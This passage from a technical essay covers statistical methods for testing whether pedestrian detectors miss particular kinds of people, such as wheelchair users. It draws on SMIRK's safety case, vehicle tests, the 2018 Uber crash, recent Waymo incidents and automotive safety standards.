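[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Two misses in ten images give a range for the miss rate of (0.392 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 6% to 51%. The table compares four results with a requirement that the detector miss at most 10% of the images of a variant.

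| Result | 95% confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 missed | At most 63% | Undecided |
| 2 of 10 missed | 6% to 51% | Undecided |
| 0 of 50 missed | At most 6% | Meets the requirement |
| 40 of 50 missed | 67% to 89% | Fails the requirement |

A tester who allows only two verdicts, "found" and "missed", has to guess in the first two rows.

The 2026 report uses a simpler interval for large samples, p̂ ± z√(p̂/n). This interval has zero width when there are no misses, so three images without a miss would give a miss rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) replaces estimates of zero with 1/(n + 1), which is 25% for three images.

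A test that allows no misses is hard on good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% requirement, but it gets through 299 images without a miss only 22% of the time. To accept good detectors more often, the tester has to allow some misses and use more images. The 2026 report gives a standard formula for the number:

n ≥ [z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable miss rate and p is the rate the tester expects. The value z₁ depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a good detector, and z₂ on the risk of accepting a bad one. With p₀ = 1%, p = 0.5% and both risks at 5% (z₁ = z₂ = 1.645), the tester needs about 3,100 images and can allow about 22 misses.

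Wiesbrock and Großmann work through a similar case, in which a developer claims a failure rate of 5%, plus or minus half a percentage point. They require at least 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. But 513 is 5.5% of 9,326, so a detector with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about half the time. They also accept error risks of 20%, which is high for a safety function.

These figures assume independent images. Suppose 300 video frames show 30 wheelchair users in ten consecutive frames each, and the detector either finds a person in all ten or misses them in all ten. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and if there are no misses, the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. Ahmed and colleagues sorted their wheelchair photographs into groups that seemed to show the same chair, and their test split has 194 images from only 109 groups. Their classifiers' F1 scores have confidence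 intervals 0.10 to 0.17 wide, so the researchers treat the differences between models as uncertain.

### False flags from many comparisons

A tester usually checks many variants. Suppose a detector is equally good at 15 variants and the tester checks each at the 5% level, with a 5% chance of flagging a variant that is no harder than the others. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. If none of the 448 two-attribute slices in the earlier example is harder than the others, the tester should expect about 22 false flags. Because these slices overlap, false flags tend to come in groups. If the people in dark coats happen to be unusually hard to see in this test set, every slice that includes dark coats looks weak.

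Li and colleagues compared miss rates for women and men in 32 combinations of detector and dataset, testing each difference at the 5% level. On the two datasets filmed only by day, one of the 16 differences was significant, about what chance would produce. On the night dataset, seven of eight were. Chance would rarely produce seven significant differences in eight independent tests, but these eight detectors were all tested on the same 2,583 people. If the women in those images happened to stand in darker places, all eight detectors would be affected, so the seven results are closer to one finding than to seven independent ones.

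Most corrections for multiple comparisons start from p-values. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the variant is no harder than the others. The usual corrections are:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 15 variants, the tester flags only p-values up to 0.0033.
- **Holm** applies the Bonferroni limit to the smallest p-value, then divides the 5% by 14 for the next, by 13 for the one after, and stops at the first failure. It also keeps the chance of any false flag at 5%, and never flags fewer variants than Bonferroni.
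- **Benjamini-Hochberg** limits the expected share of flags that are false. The tester ranks the p-values, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/15, and flags everything up to that rank.

Suppose the five smallest of 15 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.1. With no correction, the tester flags five variants at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni and Holm leave only the first, while Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four, because 0.012 is below 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.0133. Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better choice for deciding which images to collect, since one unnecessary collection does little harm.

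A stricter significance limit makes the tester more likely to overlook real weaknesses. Suppose a detector misses 10% of ordinary pedestrians and 25% of wheelchair users, and the test set has 50 wheelchair users. The table shows how the Bonferroni correction affects the chance of noticing this difference.

| Number of comparisons | Misses needed for a flag (of 50) | Chance of flagging the real weakness |
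|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84% |
| 15 | 12 | 62% |
| 448 | 15 | 25% |

A tester can reduce this loss by naming a few variants in advance, such as wheelchair users and children, and testing them separately from the wider search. For the wider search, the tester can pick candidates with a lenient limit and then test those on new images. With ten real weaknesses among the 448 slices, the tester would collect new images for about 32 candidates instead of all 448.

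New images are just as necessary when a person has guessed the weakness by looking at failures. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), people described the groups that slice discovery tools had found. The number of images in a group that matched a person's description did not predict whether the model did worse on images of that kind.

### Is it the wheelchair or the distance?

A detector can really miss one variant more often than others for reasons that have little to do with the feature that defines the variant. Suppose a detector misses 5% of nearby pedestrians and 40% of distant ones, whether or not they use a wheelchair. If most wheelchair users in the test set are far away and most other pedestrians are nearby, the detector will miss a larger share of wheelchair users because of their distance.

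| | Near | Far | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 40 of 800 missed | 80 of 200 missed | 12% |
| Wheelchair | 1 of 20 missed | 32 of 80 missed | 33% |

The 21-point gap disappears when we compare people within the same distance band. Distance is a confounder here, meaning it is associated with the variant and also affects detection. The overall gap would still pass a significance test, and more images from the same streets would only make it more significant.

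With several confounders, a tester can use logistic regression:

log[m / (1 − m)] = b₀ + b₁ × wheelchair + b₂ × far + b₃ × hidden + …

Here m is the probability of a miss, and each attribute is 1 if it applies and 0 if not. The number e^b₁ is the factor by which a wheelchair multiplies the odds of a miss when the other attributes stay the same. In the example, this factor is 3.6 without distance in the regression and exactly 1 with it. Regression can adjust only for recorded attributes, and it is unreliable if the data have no wheelchair users close to the camera.

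Matching is easier to explain to a buyer. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, tried it on 24,424 simulated pedestrians from 7,394 images. They wanted to know whether a segmentation model did worse on some of the simulator's pedestrian figures because of the figures themselves. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe each pedestrian by distance, visible share of the body, size in pixels and position in the image, and rescale each number to run from 0 to 1.
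2. For each pedestrian in the smaller group, find the most similar one in the other group.
3. Drop pairs whose descriptions are more than 0.2 apart.
4. Average the difference in performance over the remaining pairs and compare it with the plain difference between the two groups.

If the matched difference is much smaller than the plain one, something other than the figure is probably responsible. The team found differences between the figures, but the figure itself was the reason in only some cases, so a developer who had collected more images of every weak figure would have wasted some effort. The limit of 0.2 is loose, though. If distances ran from 0 to 100 metres, the procedure could pair two otherwise identical pedestrians whose distances differed by 20 metres.

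Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a simpler control on real photographs, repeating their analysis with only the pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. Averaged over eight detectors, the extra miss rate for people with their legs together was 6.8 points among all pedestrians and 6.7 among the taller ones. For people seen from the side instead of the front, it rose from 3.0 to 4.2 points. Small size therefore doesn't explain these gaps. Other factors that occur with the pose might, since people who stand still may tend to stand in groups or behind parked cars.

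The tester has to decide which accompanying differences to remove. Wheelchair users are seated, so being lower than a standing person is part of using a wheelchair. With a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a wheelchair user 1.3 metres high at 20 metres appears 81 pixels tall, as does a standing person of 1.75 metres at 27 metres. Matching by pixel height compares these two and hides the disadvantage of being lower, while matching by distance keeps it. A tester should match by distance to find out whether wheelchair users are at greater risk, and by pixel height as well to find out whether the detector needs more pictures of wheelchairs or a sharper camera.

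Simulated tests can also mix up the effects of different attributes when the simulator has few pedestrian figures. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), gender and skin tone made little difference to the detection of simulated pedestrians, while detectors did poorly on small bodies and at long distances. But the simulator had only one figure for each skin tone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of skin tone from that of clothing.

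### Changing only the wheelchair

An edited photograph, in which only the pedestrian changes, is the closest match. Suppose a tester edits 100 photographs so that a person on foot becomes a wheelchair user, with these results:

| | Wheelchair user found | Wheelchair user missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person on foot found** | 70 | 18 |
| **Person on foot missed** | 4 | 8 |

The miss rate rises from 12% to 26%. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the 22 photographs where the results differ. If the edit made no difference, the miss in each of these pairs would be equally likely to be in the original or the edited version, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

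The control described earlier for edited images, in which the editor redraws the same person on foot, shows how much of this rise comes from the editing. If the miss rate on the redrawn photographs is 17%, the editing accounts for 5 of the 14 points. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a control of this kind, in which the editor replaced an object in a driving scene using another view of the same object, and detection got only slightly worse.

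*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) checks for the opposite error, a detector that responds to the edges of an edit. The test pastes patches of plain noise or road surface, which contain nothing to detect, into the scene. In a pedestrian test, a detector that draws a box around such a patch may also detect a badly edited wheelchair user only because of the edit's edges.

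Repeating a test with a second editing model is another useful check. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compares how people and vision-language models describe scenes after an editing model removes an object. The study repeated the experiment on 1,306 scenes with a very different editing model, and the gaps between people and vision-language models remained significant.

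### Where to set the limit

The B-AIS cut-off is the average of all variants, so it almost always flags something. If 15 variants have the same true miss rate, chance alone puts about half of them on the wrong side of the average, and the tester flags about seven. The rule works like a significance test with a false-alarm rate of about 50% for each variant.

Requiring a clear margin helps. *Domino* leaves the size of the margin to the application. Gannamaneni and colleagues usually flag slices whose error exceeds 1.5 times the average, which is 8.6% for a model with an average error of 5.7%. They lowered this limit for their railway model because its average error was 64.4%, so only slices above 96.6% would have been flagged. A limit relative to the average becomes useless when the whole detector is poor. For a safety requirement, a fixed maximum miss rate is better, and the tester can use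 the confidence interval to judge whether the detector meets it.

The tester must also fix the detector's confidence threshold beforehand, at the value the car will use. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.75, the overall miss rate of YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, rose from 5.9% to 62%. For the larger YOLOv12-X, the extra miss rate for people with their legs together rose from 4.6 to 15.7 percentage points. A supplier who sets the threshold after seeing the results can therefore make the gap look larger or smaller.

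Testers who compare methods for finding gaps have to weigh missed gaps against false alarms. B-AIS uses F2, which is also

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

where FN counts the overlooked gaps and FP the false alarms. One overlooked gap lowers the score as much as four false alarms. This suits safety work, because a false alarm costs money and an overlooked gap may cost a life. But four to one is a convention, and nobody has derived it from the costs of filming or of an accident.

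A respectable F2 can also hide how much work the false alarms cause. Suppose a search of 448 slices finds all ten real weaknesses and raises 22 false alarms. Its F2 is 69%, but about two-thirds of the developer's effort would go into slices that have nothing wrong with them. False alarms therefore reduce safety too, because they take time and money away from fixing the real weaknesses. The tester should report the number of false alarms next to F2, or estimate it if nobody has checked the flags.

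### Drawing the sample and reporting the result

Wiesbrock and Großmann want the test to be independent of the developer and representative of the domain. They add probabilities to the list of variants and conditions, so that a tester can sample each case as often as it occurs in reality. The 2026 report illustrates why with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure there is 90.7%.

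Combinatorial testing has this problem because it gives rare and common combinations similar weight. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested a network that recognises pedestrians' attributes and had an accuracy of about 95.5% by the developer's figure. Test images spread evenly over the attribute combinations gave a noticeably different accuracy. Images drawn in proportion to each attribute's frequency came closer to the developer's figure, and modelling how the attributes depend on one another came closer still. The researchers drew the test images from the training data, so the results show agreement with the developer's figure but not how well the network would perform on a street.

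A representative sample is a poor way to test rare variants. If 0.5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a representative sample of 1,000 contains about five wheelchair users. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest Neyman allocation, which gives more tests to groups that are large or have uncertain results. Its standard form weights each group by its share times √(m(1 − m)), where m is the group's miss rate, though their printed formula omits the square root. For a detector that misses 80% of wheelchair users and 2% of others, the standard form raises the number of wheelchair users to only 14, because it is designed to estimate the overall miss rate precisely.

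A better approach is to test a minimum number of pedestrians of each variant and correct the overall miss rate afterwards. Suppose a tester uses 300 wheelchair users, of whom the detector misses 240, and 700 other pedestrians, of whom it misses 14. The raw miss rate is 25.4%. Weighting each group by its real share, as for overall recall earlier, brings this down to 2.4%. Testing 300 wheelchair users also gives a narrow confidence interval for their miss rate. The correction works only if the shares are roughly right, and reliable counts of wheelchair users on particular roads may be hard to find.

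The 2026 report also recommends applying the required miss rate to each group separately. In its example, a railway system may miss at most one person in 100 million, but it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. With equal numbers of both, the average just about meets the requirement, although the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. To check one group, the tester draws the other conditions, such as distance and weather, as they occur for that group. This measures the risk the group's members face. Finding the cause takes a matched test, so a tester may need both. Demonstrating a rate this low with photographs is impractical, because it would take about 300 million independent images of each group without a miss.

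Before testing begins, the tester and the customer agree on the target, the accepted error risks and the conditions that need special attention, which together determine the number of images. This number is fixed in advance because a tester who keeps adding images until the interval is favourable will pass bad detectors more often than the stated 5%. The report to the customer should give the number of independent images and misses for each variant, the confidence threshold and the number of comparisons. A customer who accepts a miss rate of only 5% instead of 10% can then work out a new verdict without repeating the test.

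## What can such a test establish about a car on the road?

A test by variant produces a miss rate for single images. A car receives many images of the same person, combines them with data from other sensors and has to stop in time, so the miss rate isn't the probability that the car will hit somebody. To estimate that probability from the miss rate, a tester has to know how the rest of the car works.

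### From a box to the brakes

SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that a Swedish research project built for a driving simulator, shows the steps in a simple form:

1. The radar reports an object ahead, and the software works out the time to collision from the distance and the relative speed.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a detector from the YOLO family looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
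3. If it finds one, a second network compares the picture with the training data and rejects it if it looks too unfamiliar.
4. A few rules remove absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the remaining confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full power.

A self-driving car also needs a tracker, which links the boxes around the same person in successive images, and a predictor, which estimates where that person will go. A planner then chooses the car's speed and path.

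Some misses in a detector test would do no harm on the road. In SMIRK's tests, a box that overlapped a pedestrian with an IoU of 0.3 counted as an error, although the car would have correctly braked for the pedestrian.

The rest of the system can also discard a pedestrian whom the detector found. SMIRK's developers added step 3, which rejects objects that look unlike the training data, to stop the car from braking for cones and boxes. But it may also reject a person in a wheelchair or a Snoopy costume. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in every later image.

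Other sensors make up for the camera's misses only if the car can brake without the camera's agreement. Suppose the camera misses 20% of wheelchair users and the radar misses 5%, independently. A car that needs both sensors to agree, as SMIRK does, fails to react to 24% of them (1 − 0.8 × 0.95). A car that brakes when either sensor reports something fails to react to only 1%, but also brakes for more things that aren't people. Whether a detector is safe enough therefore depends on how the car combines it with other sensors.

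### Five chances to see the same person

A detector that misses wheelchair users in 20% of images can miss the same person several times in a row. If the results for five images were independent, the chance of missing the person in all five would be 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. They are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first miss, such as the wheels or the hidden legs, is still there in the next image. At ten images a second, five images span 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h moves 3.3 metres.

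The table shows three ways in which the detector could miss 20% of the images.

| How the misses are spread | Missed in one image | Missed in all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently over all images | 20% | 0.03% |
| One wheelchair user in ten missed 90% of the time, the others 12% | 20% | 5.9% |
| One wheelchair user in five missed every time | 20% | 20% |

A test on separate photographs can't show whether a detector finds a person in time for the car to stop. The tester needs video of each person as the car approaches, and should count as missed anyone the detector hasn't found by the last point at which the car could stop. If the car needs 22 metres to stop and the detector first finds somebody at 15 metres, that person counts as missed.

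SMIRK's developers wrote a requirement of this kind. In 99% of five-image sequences, the detector must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. On the data they kept for independent verification, it exceeded that limit in 2.3% of sequences. They counted this as a pass, although the requirement as printed allows only 1%. They had compared an earlier result with a limit of 3%, which may explain the mistake. A buyer reading a safety report should check each result against the wording of the requirement.

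### Eleven cars and a mannequin

A tester who has a whole car can skip these calculations and see whether the car reacts. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu analysed tests of 11 cars from model year 2020, supervised by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Each car approached an adult mannequin at 40 km/h on a test track, and the testers recorded whether the collision warning came on. The table totals the results for all 11 cars.

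| Light | Warnings when the mannequin crossed | Warnings when it stood or walked ahead | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 96 of 104 | 78 of 86 | 92% |
| Night, low beam | 54 of 81 | 48 of 71 | 67% |
| Night, high beam | 79 of 96 | 80 of 95 | 83% |

These totals combine very different results. By day, one car warned in all six runs with the mannequin ahead of it and in none of the six runs in which the mannequin crossed. At night on low beam, two cars made 11 runs each and gave no warning in any of them.

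Hsu used a significance test to check whether each car responded the same way to crossing and non-crossing pedestrians. The two cars that never warned on low beam pass this check, because they failed equally in both cases. A comparison between variants therefore also needs a minimum standard of performance.

Owner's manuals already list some of the kinds of pedestrian a system may miss, so a tester could use them to choose what to try next. Hsu's review lists limitations for ten of the 11 cars. One maker warns that its system may not detect small children or people in wheelchairs or on skateboards. Four makers mention people carrying luggage or other large objects, and one mentions umbrellas. The tests covered none of these cases, since the mannequin was always an adult on foot.

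A missing warning also doesn't show which part of the car failed. The detector may have missed the mannequin, or the car may have detected it and predicted that it would stay out of its path. A buyer may not care which, but the maker needs both the vehicle test and the detector test to know what to repair.

### Weighting by exposure

Testers can't drive a car past every kind of person in every kind of street. They can instead measure the miss rate in each context and weight it by how often the car will meet that context:

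R = Σ P(c) r(c), over all contexts c

Here P(c) is the share of pedestrians the car will meet in context c, r(c) is the miss rate there, and R is the overall miss rate to expect. In *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) tried this on the driving dataset BDD. They measured r(c) for a Faster R-CNN detector on 10,000 images and used it to predict recall on four subsets of the other 70,000, split by day or night and by small or large groups of people.

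To choose the contexts, they ranked features by how much each reveals about the misses and kept three: the brightness of the image (in ten steps), the type of scene (city street, residential or highway) and whether the person was in the road. This gives 60 contexts. If a context had no test images, they assumed the detector would miss everybody in it, which makes the prediction cautious.

Actual recall in the new groups ranged from 47% to 87%, and the predictions were mostly within 5 percentage points of it. Only one image showed a large group of people in the road at night, so the prediction for that group couldn't really be checked. On two other datasets, the method was off by up to about 10 points. It underestimated recall on one and overestimated it on Cityscapes, which is the more dangerous error.

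The formula works only if r(c) stays the same when the car moves to a new place. The three chosen features don't include mobility aids. If the car starts driving near a hospital, it will meet more wheelchair users and may miss more people, but the predicted R won't change. Adding "wheelchair" as a feature would double the number of contexts to 120, and most of the new ones would have no images.

Pedestrians in the road matter most, and they are also scarce in such data. The 10,000 test images contain 484 of them and 11,169 pedestrians outside the road. If recall for people in the road fell by 20 points, recall for all pedestrians would fall by only 0.8 points.

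Like overall recall in the earlier example, a correct R can look safe while a small group bears the risk. Suppose 0.5% of the people a car meets use wheelchairs. The car fails to see 10% of them in time, compared with 0.01% of everybody else. Then

R = 0.005 × 0.10 + 0.995 × 0.0001 = 0.0006

or 0.06%, which would meet a limit of 0.1%. But the car is 1,000 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as anyone else, and wheelchair users are 83% of the people it misses. On a route with half as many wheelchair users, perhaps because the kerbs are too high for them, R falls to 0.035% although no wheelchair user is any safer. R is useful for estimating how many accidents to expect. To protect each group, the customer also has to limit r(c) for every variant, as in the railway example earlier.

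### Counting the misses that could cause a crash

Another way to bring a detector's score closer to the road is to leave out the misses that can't lead to a crash soon. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, did this for CityPersons. They calculated how far ahead a car at 30 km/h has to see a pedestrian in order to stop:

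d = 2 m + 4 m + v²/(2μg) + vt

The 2 metres are a margin and the 4 metres are the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. With a speed v of 8.33 m/s, a friction coefficient μ of 0.3, gravity g of 9.81 m/s² and a processing time t of 0.4 seconds, the last two terms come to 12 and 4 metres after rounding up, so d is 22 metres. In these images a person 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels high. Clearly visible pedestrians of at least that height form the "foreground", and the filtered miss rate is

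MR = missed foreground pedestrians / all foreground pedestrians

They also separated false positives into boxes misplaced on a real pedestrian and "ghost detections", which are unrelated to any pedestrian and could make a car brake for no reason. They then averaged the filtered miss rate over nine thresholds, as in the log-average miss rate, but set the thresholds by the number of ghost detections per image. The table compares four kinds of detector, each trained 11 times.

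| Feature-extracting network | Usual log-average miss rate | Foreground only, with ghost detections |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The networks that rank second and last on the usual measure swap places on the new one. The new ranking is uncertain too, because the confidence intervals overlap for several pairs of networks and the foreground has only 348 pedestrians. But a buyer who chose by the usual score could easily pick a detector that does worse on the people nearest the car.

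Feifel and colleagues also looked for the highest confidence threshold at which each detector misses as few foreground pedestrians as possible. At that threshold, each detector missed at most one of them (0.29%). But each also produced at least 0.48 ghost detections per image, or about five a second at ten images a second, which the tracker and other sensors would have to remove.

The height limit assumes that everybody is 1.7 metres tall, which is a problem when testing variants. A wheelchair user whose head is 1.3 metres above the ground reaches 190 pixels only at about 17 metres, and a child 1.1 metres tall at about 14. Between 22 metres and those distances, where the car still has room to stop, the metric counts them as background. The metric also leaves partly hidden people out of the foreground. Feifel and colleagues expect that depth information would improve the categories, and a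 tester who has laser-scan data should select pedestrians by distance instead of height.

### A woman pushing a bicycle

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, it was 9:58 in the evening, and the road was dry and lit by street lamps.

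The car combined radar, laser and camera data, as KPBS (2019) reported, and its radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Fortune (2019), the system first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times, and its design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News) quotes the NTSB's finding that the system "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian", although it tracked her until the crash. Because the labels kept changing, the system could not predict her path, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the findings.

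At the road's speed limit of 45 mph, a car travels 113 metres in 5.6 seconds and 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², it needs 29 metres to stop. The car could therefore easily have stopped after the first radar reading but not after the late one, although hard braking would still have cut its speed to about 18 mph.

A test by variant could have helped here. A person pushing a bicycle is a common variant, and datasets label it differently. A tester who showed the system videos of such people and recorded the label in every image would probably have seen the label change, but one who checked only whether the system reported something at that spot would have passed the system. Neither test would have revealed that the predictor ignored people crossing outside a crosswalk.

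The crash had other causes. The operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone. Uber's Arizona test programme lacked a formal safety plan, and the company had gone from two people per car to one five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog California (2019). The braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, but that is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied.

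### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

The recent official cases involve Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and most are not known to be detection failures.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Based on its own model, Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

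The car braked, so it evidently reacted to the child, and a better detector could not have seen the child through the SUV. NHTSA is investigating, among other things, whether the car showed proper caution near a school, according to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*. That question concerns the planner. If the car had been doing 16 mph instead of 17 and had braked at the same point with the same force, it would just about have stopped in time (√(17² − 6²) = 15.9).

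NHTSA also opened an investigation in October 2025 after footage showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus that was unloading children in Atlanta, according to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. Waymo recalled its software that December. In 2026 the agency began to examine whether the fix had worked on 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions. A car may pass a stopped bus because it doesn't recognise the flashing lights, or because it recognises them but plans badly, and a test of pedestrian detection covers neither problem.

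Counting crash reports by keyword can also mislead. In July 2026 Waymo reported a crash in Los Angeles in which a pedestrian was seriously injured, but another car had hit the pedestrian and then crossed the road into the Waymo (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). In Miami Beach the same month, another car knocked a cyclist down and pushed the bicycle into a stationary Waymo (The Machine Record, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). Both cases fall under "Waymo, serious injury", but neither is evidence of a detection failure.

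These cases can't show that the cars detect every variant well, either. Wheelchair users are a small share of pedestrians, and a car can fail to detect somebody many times without hitting them. Near misses would be more informative than crashes, but companies publish data on few of them.

### What the standards ask for

Three documents set out what a developer has to show.

ISO 21448 (2022) deals with the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as a detector that works exactly as built but misses wheelchair users. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to verify that the system copes with the known hazardous scenarios. The developer also has to look for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk from them is acceptably low. Listing variants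 of pedestrian, such as people with guide canes, turns unknown cases into known ones that the developer can test.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers should derive requirements for the training and test data from the safety requirements, check the data for shortcomings, and monitor the system after release. A lack of wheelchair users in the data would count as a shortcoming.

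UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without a human driver, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the product is safe enough for its use. The developer has to argue that the data and tests cover the operational design domain, and update the argument with anything unexpected found on the road.

None of the three sets a maximum miss rate for wheelchair users, so the developer has to choose the limit and defend it. This makes the written specification of variants important, because an assessor can ask why a variant isn't on it.

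### Where the list enters a safety case

SMIRK's developers published their complete safety case. They used AMLAS, a framework from the University of York that divides the safety argument for a machine-learning component into six stages and 34 documents. The table shows where a list of pedestrian variants would enter that argument.

| Part of the safety case | What SMIRK has | What a list of variants would add |
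|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Find pedestrians of any size and appearance, in any upright pose | People who sit or lie |
| Data | "All types of pedestrians" in the domain, using eight figures from the simulator | Wheelchairs, canes, umbrellas, costumes |
| Tests of the detector | Slices by distance, speed, sex, partial view and for children | A slice and a limit for each variant |
| Tests of the system | 25 scenarios covering every pair of conditions | Each variant among the conditions |
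| Log of known errors | Lower scores for distant children and partly visible people | The variants that failed |

SMIRK is designed only for upright pedestrians, so its safety case can be complete on its own terms without covering wheelchair users or anyone else who sits or lies on the road. The developers state this openly. The exclusion does no harm in a simulator with eight walking figures, but it would on a real country road, because a wheelchair user doesn't know that the car's requirements exclude them.

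A list of pedestrian types can omit a variant without anybody deciding to drop it. The developers derived the population from the simulator's catalogue, which has no female road workers and no girls. They then adjusted the mix to resemble fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden and raised the share of women for fairness. These careful adjustments changed the balance between types but couldn't add a type that the catalogue lacks.

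The training data contained only three adult figures, and the developers kept the child for the final verification. The detector missed the child in only 249 of 30,731 images taken within 50 metres, or 0.81%, against a limit of 7%. This is encouraging, because the detector had generalised to a variant it had never seen. But all those images show one child, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of images of different children would be.

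A perfect detection score doesn't prevent a collision if the pedestrian appears too late. In all 25 system test scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres in front of the car.

SMIRK assists a human driver, and its hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. A miss-rate limit of 7% per image is hard to defend in a car without a driver, so a supplier who moves a detector from a driver-assistance system to a driverless car can't carry over the old limits.

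### Can a finite list be enough?

Supporters of testing by variant can point out that a failure is more conclusive than a pass. If a detector misses most wheelchair users in clear daylight photographs and the car can't brake for them without the detector, the car is unfit for streets where wheelchair users travel, however well the detector performs on average. These tests also cost much less than road tests, and a developer can repeat them for every new version.

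The objection is that no list covers every kind of pedestrian on the road. A detector can pass every test for 100 kinds and then encounter one that wasn't tested, and the results don't show how many such kinds remain. Herzberg's case supports both views. A woman pushing a bicycle across a street is ordinary enough to belong on any careful list, but the developers hadn't allowed for her crossing where she did.

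A detector's failure to recognise some kinds of pedestrian matters less if the car brakes for any large object in its path. The car still has to recognise somebody on the pavement who is about to step out, because it has to predict what they will do before they are in its way. Braking for everything also carries risks, and SMIRK's developers consider needless emergency braking potentially fatal too. They chose to have the system reject unfamiliar objects, which protects the cars behind but increases the danger to people it rejects as unfamiliar.

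B-AIS depends on its list in the same way. It also tests the detector before deployment, on still pictures, so it gives no evidence of how a car will behave on the road. A developer who uses it should also record the pedestrians whom deployed cars detect late or label inconsistently, and add each new kind to the list before releasing the next version.
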